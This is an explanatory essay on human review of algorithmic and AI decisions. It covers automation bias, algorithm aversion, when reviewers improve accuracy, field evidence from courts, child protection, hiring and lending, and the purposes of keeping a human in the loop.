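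They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. Those with advice could see how the model graded each characteristic. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

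The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

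Even this weak influence changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led to discrimination against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

The comparison is a hard test of human oversight because the generic models were also more accurate, at about 91% against 85% for the fair ones, which gave anyone paid for picking good performers a financial reason to follow the discriminatory advice. Many employers and lenders create the same conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals often put their company's interests before fairness.

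In interviews, participants said they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than the model could. This belief is a common source of distrust, and it is sometimes correct. Distrust is unwarranted when someone rejects advice that would have improved their decisions by their own standard. If these participants wanted to maximise their pay, most of them rejected such advice.

In court, it is harder to tell whether people who depart from a machine's forecast distrust it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study of Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The leniency could mean that the judges distrusted the forecasts. They might equally have accepted that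 young defendants were likely to reoffend but considered youth a reason for mercy.

### Why agreement is easier to defend

Some reviewers agree with a system even when they suspect it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* notes that operators may be afraid to override a system in case its recommendation later proves correct. Reviewers who wrongly agree can share the blame with the software and the managers who bought it, whereas a wrong override is their own decision, usually with a written reason attached.

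Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the software is wrong about a customer. If wrongly overriding and wrongly agreeing do equal harm, the bank would want an override. But suppose the analyst expects ten units of blame for a mistaken override and only two for mistakenly agreeing. The expected blame is then 0.4 × 10 = 4 units for overriding and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for agreeing. The analyst would need to be more than 83% sure that the software was wrong before overriding became the safer choice for them. This incentive to agree does not depend on any psychological bias, and training the analyst to spot errors would not remove it.

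Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets can also make it rational for people to rely on a system. An analyst who has five minutes per alert can agree with the system in one minute, while overriding it may take an hour of research.

Reviewers don't always have an incentive to agree with the machine. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a correct one. US banks have good reason to report activity when in doubt, so a nervous analyst may override software that recommends closing an alert.

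Telling people they are accountable for their decisions may not be enough to improve those decisions. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of the pilots in their study, it made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

### Trials with language models

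A language model can give its recommendation as a fluent argument, which may be harder to doubt than a score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

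Doctors who received the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, the average gap across all six cases was 14 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on the three cases without them, they lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. All the doctors had been trained and could choose whether to use the model, but the errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

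*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a 2026 trial with 72 doctors who had AI training. It used a similar design with ChatGPT-5.1 and found that warnings about doubtful recommendations improved their scores. In both trials, half of the cases had planted errors. Real errors are probably much rarer, which could make reviewers less watchful.

People may rely too much on advice in general, not just on advice from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. How easily someone can check the advice probably matters more than its source. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan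 by looking at that spot, but an analyst checking a paragraph on why a restaurant's cash deposits make sense has to go through the account again, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

Spatola found that people who received direct answers relied on them more over time, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. The six-case trials were too short to capture this effect.

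### Ability and willingness to override

A reviewer may have a low catch rate because they cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, or because they can but are reluctant to override. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each output is and overrides the output when that impression passes a threshold. The reviewer's ability is how much more wrong the incorrect outputs seem than the correct ones, on average, and their willingness to override is greater when the threshold is lower.

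If both sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread, ability can be calculated from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. A d′ of zero means the reviewer overrides wrong and correct outputs at the same rate.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Four reviewers check the same decisions:

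| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-override rate | d′ | Agreement with system | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | 1.6 | 90.5% | 95 |
| Same ability, readier to override | 80% | 21% | 1.6 | 73.1% | 209 |
| More able | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 87.5% | 65 |
| Overrides at random | 10% | 10% | 0 | 90.0% | 180 |

The second reviewer catches 30 more errors than the first but overrides 144 more correct decisions. Urging reviewers to be more sceptical can do harm if it changes only their threshold for overriding. When errors are rare, some reluctance to override is sensible, unless a missed error is much worse than a needless override. Complacency mainly reduces reviewers' ability to tell wrong decisions from correct ones, because they can't use evidence they haven't looked at. Fear of blame mainly changes their threshold.

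The first and last reviewers agree with the system almost equally often, even though one is useful and the other is guessing. It is therefore impossible to tell from the agreement rate alone whether people are rubber-stamping outputs, meaning that they approve them without really considering them.

Spanish police use software called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and a formula adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much police protection the woman receives. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the software's score in 95% of cases, and argues that they were handing their decisions over to it. The auditors took this figure from a 2014 study because the ministry never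 gave them access to its data.

At that rate, the officers could have been picking out the one woman in twenty whose danger the formula had underestimated, or raising scores more or less at random. They were allowed to raise a score but not lower it, so leaving a score they thought was too high counted as agreement.

Other evidence suggests that many of the formula's scores needed correcting. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a study by the system's developers that measured its accuracy at between 0.658 and 0.8. This means that the formula scores a woman who is later attacked again higher than one who is not about 66% to 80% of the time. A New York Times investigation, which the AI Incident Database reposted, found that about 14% of women scored as low risk had reported further harm. In 55 of the 98 killings that a judicial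 review examined, VioGén had scored the victim as negligible or low risk. But officers could have improved on those scores only if they knew something the formula had missed.

A change in the agreement rate can reveal more than its level. Eticas cites a report that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload. Nothing obvious would have made the formula more accurate then, so it is more likely that officers were checking less.

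A proper test would compare how often officers raised scores for women whose danger the formula underestimated with how often they did so for other women. Outcomes alone can't show which women were in which group, because a higher score brings more protection. If an officer raises a score and the police then prevent an attack, the record will look as if the officer was wrong.

The system has also changed since 2014. The second version of VioGén dates from October 2024 and a new police protocol from July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the police train officers to overrule VioGén's recommendations. It is unclear how often they now do so or whether they choose the right cases. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina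 was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the criminologist Juan Jose Medina says "we don't have good answers" about how officers use the tool.

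## When a human reviewer makes decisions more accurate

A reviewer can catch some of a machine's errors and still make its decisions worse overall by overturning too many correct ones. Proposals to have people check software's decisions often assume this won't happen.

### The argument for combining people and machines

The reasoning behind that assumption has four premises:

1. Machines make mistakes.
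2. People make mistakes.
3. People and machines tend to make them in different cases.
4. In a given case, someone can tell whose answer to trust.

If all four are true, a person and a machine together should make fewer mistakes than either alone. The first two are widely accepted, and there is some good evidence for the third. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, people and language models struggled with different kinds of questions.

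The fourth premise is the hardest to meet. Suppose a bank's software decides 90% of cases correctly, an analyst working alone decides 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. At least one of them is right in 98% of cases, but they disagree in 26 of every 100, and somebody has to choose between them. The software is right in 18 of those 26 cases and the analyst in eight. Tossing a coin would bring overall accuracy to 85%, below the software's 90%. Always choosing the software's answer would give 90%, the same accuracy as without the analyst. To beat 90%, whoever chooses has to pick the right answer in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or over 69% of them.

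That person is usually the analyst, who is one of the two parties to the disagreement and whose confidence is a poor guide.

### The break-even condition

The same point can be put in terms of the reviewer's catch rate and false-override rate. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong output makes it right, and overriding a correct one makes it wrong. The reviewer therefore fixes a share *c* × *e* of all cases and spoils a share *f* × (1 − *e*). Review improves accuracy only if

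*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches 40 of the 100 errors (a 40% catch rate) but also overturns 72 of the 900 correct outputs (an 8% false-override rate). That leaves 60 original errors and adds 72 new ones, for a total of 132. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86.8%, even though the two rates make the reviewer look careful.

Reviewers make decisions more accurate when more than half of their overrides are right. Here only 40 of 112 were, or 36%. Testing this takes less work than checking all 1,000 cases, because an organisation needs to establish the truth only for the cases its reviewers overrode.

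As software becomes more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly override. The table shows the highest false-override rate at which a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors does not reduce accuracy.

| Software's error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 cases | Highest tolerable false-override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 10% |
| 10% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 2.1% |
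| 1% | 4 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who was useful last year can therefore do harm this year, without changing, if the software improves. The cautious reviewer in the earlier comparison caught half the errors and overrode 5% of the correct outputs. When the software got 100 cases in 1,000 wrong, this reviewer reduced the errors to 95. If a new version gets only 50 wrong, the reviewer, working at the same rates, will raise the errors to about 72.

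The reviewer could respond by overriding only the most glaring mistakes. But if their ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones stays the same, their best possible gain under the signal detection model is about four cases in 1,000 with the new version, compared with about 16 with the old one.

Some compliance work is far from that point. On the benchmark of anti-money-laundering investigations, the best AI model passed only 43%. If software got 57% of its cases wrong and reviewers caught 40% of those, review would improve accuracy as long as reviewers spoiled no more than 53% of the software's correct work. But a reviewer who spots a bad investigation still has to produce a better one, because an investigation is more than a yes-or-no decision.

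The condition also treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If leaving a wrong output in place costs *L* and overturning a correct one costs *R*, review is worthwhile when

*c* × *e* × *L* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *R*

In the bank example, the software closed 1,000 alerts, 50 of them wrongly. The analyst reopened 20 of those 50, along with 95 that had been closed correctly. This raised the number of errors from 50 to 125, made up of 30 remaining wrong closures and 95 needless reopenings. But a needless reopening wastes a few hours, while a wrong closure may let a launderer carry on. If the bank considers a wrong closure at least five times as bad as a needless reopening, the analyst is doing more good than harm.

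A reviewer whose overrides are mostly right can still do more harm than good. For example, an official who checks benefit approvals might catch small overpayments but sometimes cut off a family that qualifies. Those few wrong overrides could do more harm than the overpayments.

The calculation should also include the cost of the reviewer's time. The community bank that GAO studied spent roughly $5 per alert. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 closed alerts would cost about $5,000, or $250 for each of the 20 errors caught.

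### What laboratory experiments have found

Researchers use two standards to judge whether a person and a machine work well together. Augmentation means the person does better with the machine than without it. Synergy means the pair does better than either does alone. If an analyst is right 70% of the time, the software 90% and the pair 80%, there is augmentation but no synergy, and the bank would get more accurate decisions by letting the software decide alone.

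*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and produced 370 results. To compare tasks as different as classifying images and predicting house prices, the paper expressed each result as a standardised difference, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread in participants' scores.

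| Comparison | Average standardised difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone (augmentation) | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 |
| Synergy where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Synergy where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

People did much better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. As the last two rows show, the pair did better than either alone when the person was more accurate, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

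In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, researchers varied the task but kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. If the errors had been unrelated, at least one of the two would have been right about 95% of the time with the birds and 88% with the reviews. Both tasks therefore left plenty of room for the pair to do better than either the people or the AI alone, but the pair did so only with the birds.

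Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for saying which of the AI's answers are wrong. This hypothesis plausibly explains why the fourth premise holds in some places and not in others, but they did not test it directly.

Most of the results came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. The average synergy for these tasks was −0.27. For tasks such as writing, it was +0.19, but with only 34 results this could be chance. Most compliance decisions resemble the decision tasks, while drafting the narrative of a suspicious activity report resembles the writing tasks. Whether the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

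The experiments varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. There were also signs that researchers were more likely to publish results that favoured augmentation, so +0.64 may be too high. There were no such signs for synergy. The AI in these experiments is now at least three years old. Newer systems could change the averages, but not necessarily for the better, because a more accurate AI will outperform people on more tasks, and adding a person to such tasks made results worse in the experiments.

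Human review can make decisions less accurate. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025) is an interview with Alex Moehring of Purdue University about two experiments with older classification models. In one, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they were less accurate than the AI alone because they sometimes overrode it, even at 95% confidence. They did this mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

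In the other experiment, more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI that was more accurate than about three quarters of them. Seeing the AI's assessment did not make them more accurate on average, because their accuracy rose when the assessment was confident but fell when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the assessment too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

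A compliance analyst could make the same mistake. Suppose the analyst initially saw a 50% chance that the restaurant owner was structuring, and the ten cash deposits raised that to 70%. The software also gives 70%, based on the same deposits. If the two estimates came from separate evidence, combining them would justify about 84%. Since they come from the same deposits, their agreement adds no new evidence, and the right answer is still 70%.

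### Feedback and fair tests

The pessimistic average may partly reflect how researchers set up their experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked how much chance participants had to learn in the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results. Typically, participants attended one session with no practice and made about 30 decisions without finding out whether any were right. Only ten of the papers included a version of the experiment that gave participants this feedback. The fourth premise requires people to discover which kinds of case the AI gets wrong, and they can't do that if they never learn the outcomes.

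Average synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the averages were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, a larger gap. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive unless people can check over time how often answers with that kind of explanation are right.

The evidence for this is thin. The +0.30 estimate has a plausible range from −0.18 to +0.48, so the true figure could be zero or below. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked for several such differences and the direction of the results stayed the same, but they say only new experiments could establish the cause. All 370 results also came from laboratory or online tests.

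Analysts who review money laundering alerts seldom find out whether their decisions were right. If reviewers go from making decisions less accurate to making them more accurate by learning from feedback, these analysts are less likely than many other reviewers to improve accuracy.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) raises the more basic objection that researchers can't call a decision biased unless participants had enough information to work out the best one. Someone who takes an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain has not made a mistake just because it stays dry. To judge the choice, researchers need to know what the person knew about the chance of rain and how much they minded getting wet.

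One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights that might be delayed. Participants gain 0.5 points for booking a flight that leaves on time and lose 1 for booking a delayed one. They lose 0.5 for turning down an on-time flight and gain 0.8 for turning down a delayed one. If the probability of delay is *p*, the average score is 0.5 − 1.5*p* for booking and −0.5 + 1.3*p* for not booking, so the best policy is to book whenever *p* is below about 36%. A participant who doesn't know the points can't find that threshold, and one who doesn't know how often flights are delayed may not be able to estimate *p*. In either case, a researcher who finds that participants chose badly has learned little about human irrationality.

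Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but in only ten of those studies did they give participants enough information in at least one version of the task.

This objection casts more doubt on explanations of why people did badly than on the finding that they did. If a human-AI pair scored 69% and the AI alone scored 73%, the AI alone was more accurate at that task, whatever the participants thought they were supposed to do. But better instructions might have raised the 69%. The objection also applies to workplaces. An analyst can't work out when an override is worth making if nobody has told them how often the software errs, or how the bank weighs a missed launderer against a needless report.

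### Child-protection hotlines

When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, a US child-protection agency has to decide whether to investigate the family. Agencies can't investigate every report, and some give their staff a risk score to help them choose which ones to pursue. Two studies of these decisions provide some of the best evidence for human involvement.

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that used administrative records to estimate how likely a child was to be taken into care or reported again, and displayed a score from 1 to 20. Hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the cases with the highest estimated risk of removal from home. The county later found that a technical fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, so some of the displayed scores were too high or too low.

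*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used records up to the end of 2017 to check whether the workers had noticed this accident, and found that to a considerable extent they had. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but to only about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had chosen well.

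They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They sent investigators in 66% of all cases flagged as needing approval to skip an investigation, and in 57% of those the fault had wrongly flagged. So they overrode 43% of the wrong flags and just under 34% of the correct ones. If the correct score were always the right answer, overriding flags at those rates would do more harm than good unless at least about 40% of the flags were wrong.

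But the score was never meant to decide cases by itself. A family with a long record might have had an investigation the month before, or the caller might have described something that was not abuse. Many overrides that count as mistakes by this measure were probably sensible. The study therefore shows that workers could detect faulty scores, but not how accurate their decisions were overall.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded partly because they heard the allegation, which the tool did not use. They could also look up the original records, which still had the correct values where the fault had produced zeros, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score in front of them might not do as well.

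Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each morning to discuss new reports. For a randomly chosen half of the families, the teams could look up a score predicting whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The tool used a fairly simple statistical model of the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation.

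Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records that the agency's staff never saw. Children whose teams had the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. The teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but not more of them, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

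Teams with the tool were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children than teams without it, so they didn't get these results by following the score. Their notes suggest that summing up the family's history in a number left them more time to discuss what had changed, who had custody and how the other children were doing. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases. The teams also became better at deciding which high scores to disregard. Among children with the maximum score whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams didn't have the tool and 0.1 above average when they did.

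This is good evidence of augmentation in consequential decisions at a real workplace. The evidence for synergy is weaker. State law requires the agency to investigate some allegations regardless of the score, so the trial could not include a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams with the tool did better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. An algorithm with access to the allegation would also have been harder for the teams to outperform. Current language models can read a written account of a phone call, which neither of these tools could do.

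### Judges and hiring managers

Bail judges had far less success with their overrides. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020 and found, as noted earlier, that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges saw recommendations based on a points system, and they overrode 12% of those to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one.

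A judge may override a recommendation to detain because he or she is more lenient than the algorithm, and leniency is not an error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

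The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about the same experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, in similar-looking cases. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they paid attention to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases. After hearing one in which someone on release had committed a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants.

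So a court that knew who its best judges were could gain accuracy by letting only them override the algorithm. But to identify them, it would need years of outcomes for each judge, because it could not tell from seniority or from how often a judge disagreed with the algorithm.

The judges also had less information beyond what the algorithm used than the child-protection teams did. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes. That report contained everything the algorithm used and a few additional facts, such as whether the defendant was homeless. The child-protection teams spent their meetings discussing the allegation, which was the most important fact in the case and which the tool did not use. A reviewer with substantial extra information is more likely to satisfy the third premise, and perhaps the fourth, since a fact the machine lacked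 is a reason to distrust its answer in that case.

Hiring managers have extra information of this kind because they meet the applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. Firms paid for weeks of training, but half the workers left within about 99 days, so the researchers judged each hire mainly by how long the person stayed. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 15%, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

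The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, the managers who made more exceptions instead hired people who left sooner, and there was no sign that these people worked faster while they stayed.

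However, nobody randomly assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions, and Hoffman and colleagues could not see who had been offered a job. A manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. The researchers tried to allow for this and got similar results. Their finding is also an average, so some exceptions could still have been very good.

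### Lending

Lending decisions resemble compliance decisions, and lenders eventually learn who repaid. In 2013 a large US car-loan company began randomly assigning each application to either an automated system or a human underwriter. Loans that the system approved earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those the underwriters approved, according to *Rise of the Machines*. The underwriters did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones.

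That counts against the common view that software should handle the easy cases and people the hard ones. It also differs from the child-protection trial, where people with a score did best in complicated cases. But the lender compared a machine with underwriters working without one, and did not test the two together. The underwriters may have struggled with complicated files because they had no score to help them. Some of the gap may also reflect incentives, since it was wider where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

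In another lending study, Costello, Down and Mehta ran an experiment with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit and rely on a machine-generated score. They let a randomly chosen group of the firms adjust the score at their discretion. The adjustments slightly improved on the machine's recommendations, according to a summary in slides for *Rise of the Machines*.

*Second Opinions* examines LendingClub, an online lender that randomly picks some borrowers for a human check. Checked borrowers ended up with higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles. The increases helped predict who would default, beyond the AI's own prediction, so the reviewers had evidently found something the model had missed. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), an experiment at a large European savings bank, giving a banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not noticeably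 change its quality.

How a lender asks its staff to use the software may also matter. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. These officers probably became better at choosing which recommendations to reject, rather than just rejecting more of them.

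Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied when loan officers at a small-business lender added profit beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned. Officers contributed more when they collected and used soft information, meaning facts that don't fit easily into a database, such as how well an owner seems to understand the business. They contributed less when they were tired, distrusted algorithms in general or had interests that conflicted with the lender's. An officer who visits a restaurant and finds the kitchen closed has information the model lacks, but it improves the decision only if the officer is alert enough to use it and has no personal incentive to approve the loan anyway.

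## What makes human involvement meaningful

Organisations have reasons besides accuracy for putting a person into an automated process. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine in *Humans in the Loop* and complain that lawmakers who require a "human in the loop" rarely explain what the human is supposed to do there. The person's purpose determines what powers and information they need and how to judge whether they are succeeding.

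Many laws and guidelines call for "meaningful" human involvement. Roughly, this means that a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. That is a good test for a reviewer who corrects mistakes, but it fits some other purposes of human involvement badly.

### Five purposes

The most familiar purpose of human involvement is to correct errors. The software's facts may be wrong. Its output may also suit most people but not the person being assessed. For example, a program may estimate the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse them. Or the output may fit the data but repeat a bias that society rejects.

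Michigan's unemployment agency left out this check when it used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. MIDAS sent people questionnaires through online mailboxes they often did not look at, charged them with fraud and, if they did not respond, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer was involved. The reviewers may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped, and a 44% error rate is still very bad. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

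A second purpose is to give reasons, which requires the person to understand why the system reached its result but not to have the power to change it. In 2011 Houston's school district declined to renew more than 200 teachers' contracts because of low scores from a proprietary formula based on their pupils' test results. The teachers could not find out how the formula worked, and a manager with no more information than they had could not have explained the decision to them.

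People can also invent a plausible reason for a result they don't understand. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. An organisation could therefore make a decision look more legitimate by having a person announce it, even if the person's explanation was false.

Respecting dignity requires someone who listens to the person affected and treats them as more than a set of data. Bearing responsibility requires someone who can answer for the decision, to a court or to the person it harmed. The last of the five purposes is to slow a process down. A regulator worried about high-speed trading could require a person to approve each trade, which would serve this purpose only if the person worked more slowly than the software.

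Someone who serves one of these purposes well may be unable to serve another. Suppose a bank's software recommends closing the restaurant owner's account. An analyst with the full transaction history may be the best person to spot a mistake, but never speaks to the owner. The branch manager can listen to the owner but cannot reopen the case. The head of compliance, who signs a monthly list of closures, can answer to the regulator for the policy without knowing anything about this customer. The bank could truthfully say it had a human in the loop if any one of them were involved.

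Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people involved in automated decisions are there mainly to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. They also warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs may claim they are needed to catch errors. Protecting jobs can be a legitimate aim, but if a doctor's presence makes treatment worse, patients should know that the doctor is there to protect jobs.

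### Whether people are owed a human decision

Some lawyers, particularly in Europe, regard having a human decision-maker as a fundamental right. Crootof and colleagues describe the argument that software reduces a person to a "data shadow", an incomplete image made from records, and so denies them the chance to say who they are. On the strong version, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. A weaker version values the human decision-maker for what they do, such as listening or considering unusual circumstances.

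The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a different argument, which they call role-reversibility. As a review in Jotwell explains it, anyone who dispenses justice in a democracy should also be subject to the laws they apply. A judge who sends someone to prison could end up there too, which is not true of a program. Evidence that the program makes fewer mistakes does not refute this argument, although it does mean that keeping a human judge would lead to more of them. The argument is strongest for criminal courts and weaker for a bank deciding whether to raise an alert. It also assumes that the judge makes the decision, since a defendant gains little from a judge who signs whatever the software recommends.

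Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that a right to a human decision would serve people well. He cites a 2011 study of disability claims at one office of the US Social Security Administration. Among the office's 15 most active judges, the share of claims granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Unless those judges received very different cases, an applicant's benefits depended heavily on who heard the claim. Software that decided more accurately and consistently would have given many applicants a better result.

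Coglianese proposes a right to human empathy instead. US courts decide how much process an agency owes someone by weighing the interest at stake, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Cheap, accurate software would do well on that test, which gives almost no weight to being heard. He wants courts to ask whether some decisions are important enough that agencies should offer human contact and help alongside the automated process. Automation might free up staff for this. One study he cites found that US federal employees spent about 2% of their time communicating with customers and others outside their agencies.

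But an agency would have to choose to spend the savings that way. Australia's Department of Human Services did the opposite with Robodebt when it left the compliance division's phone number off its letters. Empathy is also a poor substitute for correcting a wrong decision. Colorado's software wrongly refused Medicaid to cancer patients, and a sympathetic official who couldn't override the system would have been little help to them.

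The case for a human hearing, with someone who can reopen the decision, seems stronger than the case for having a human make every decision. The case for a hearing also depends on what is at stake. There is far more to discuss when an agency stops someone's disability payments than when a bank files a routine report on a $12,000 cash deposit. But a hearing protects only the people who know about it and have the time and confidence to ask for one.

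### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology and those who designed, bought and deployed it.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of the US destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with another ship in August 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed the wrong station had control. The Navy found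 the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

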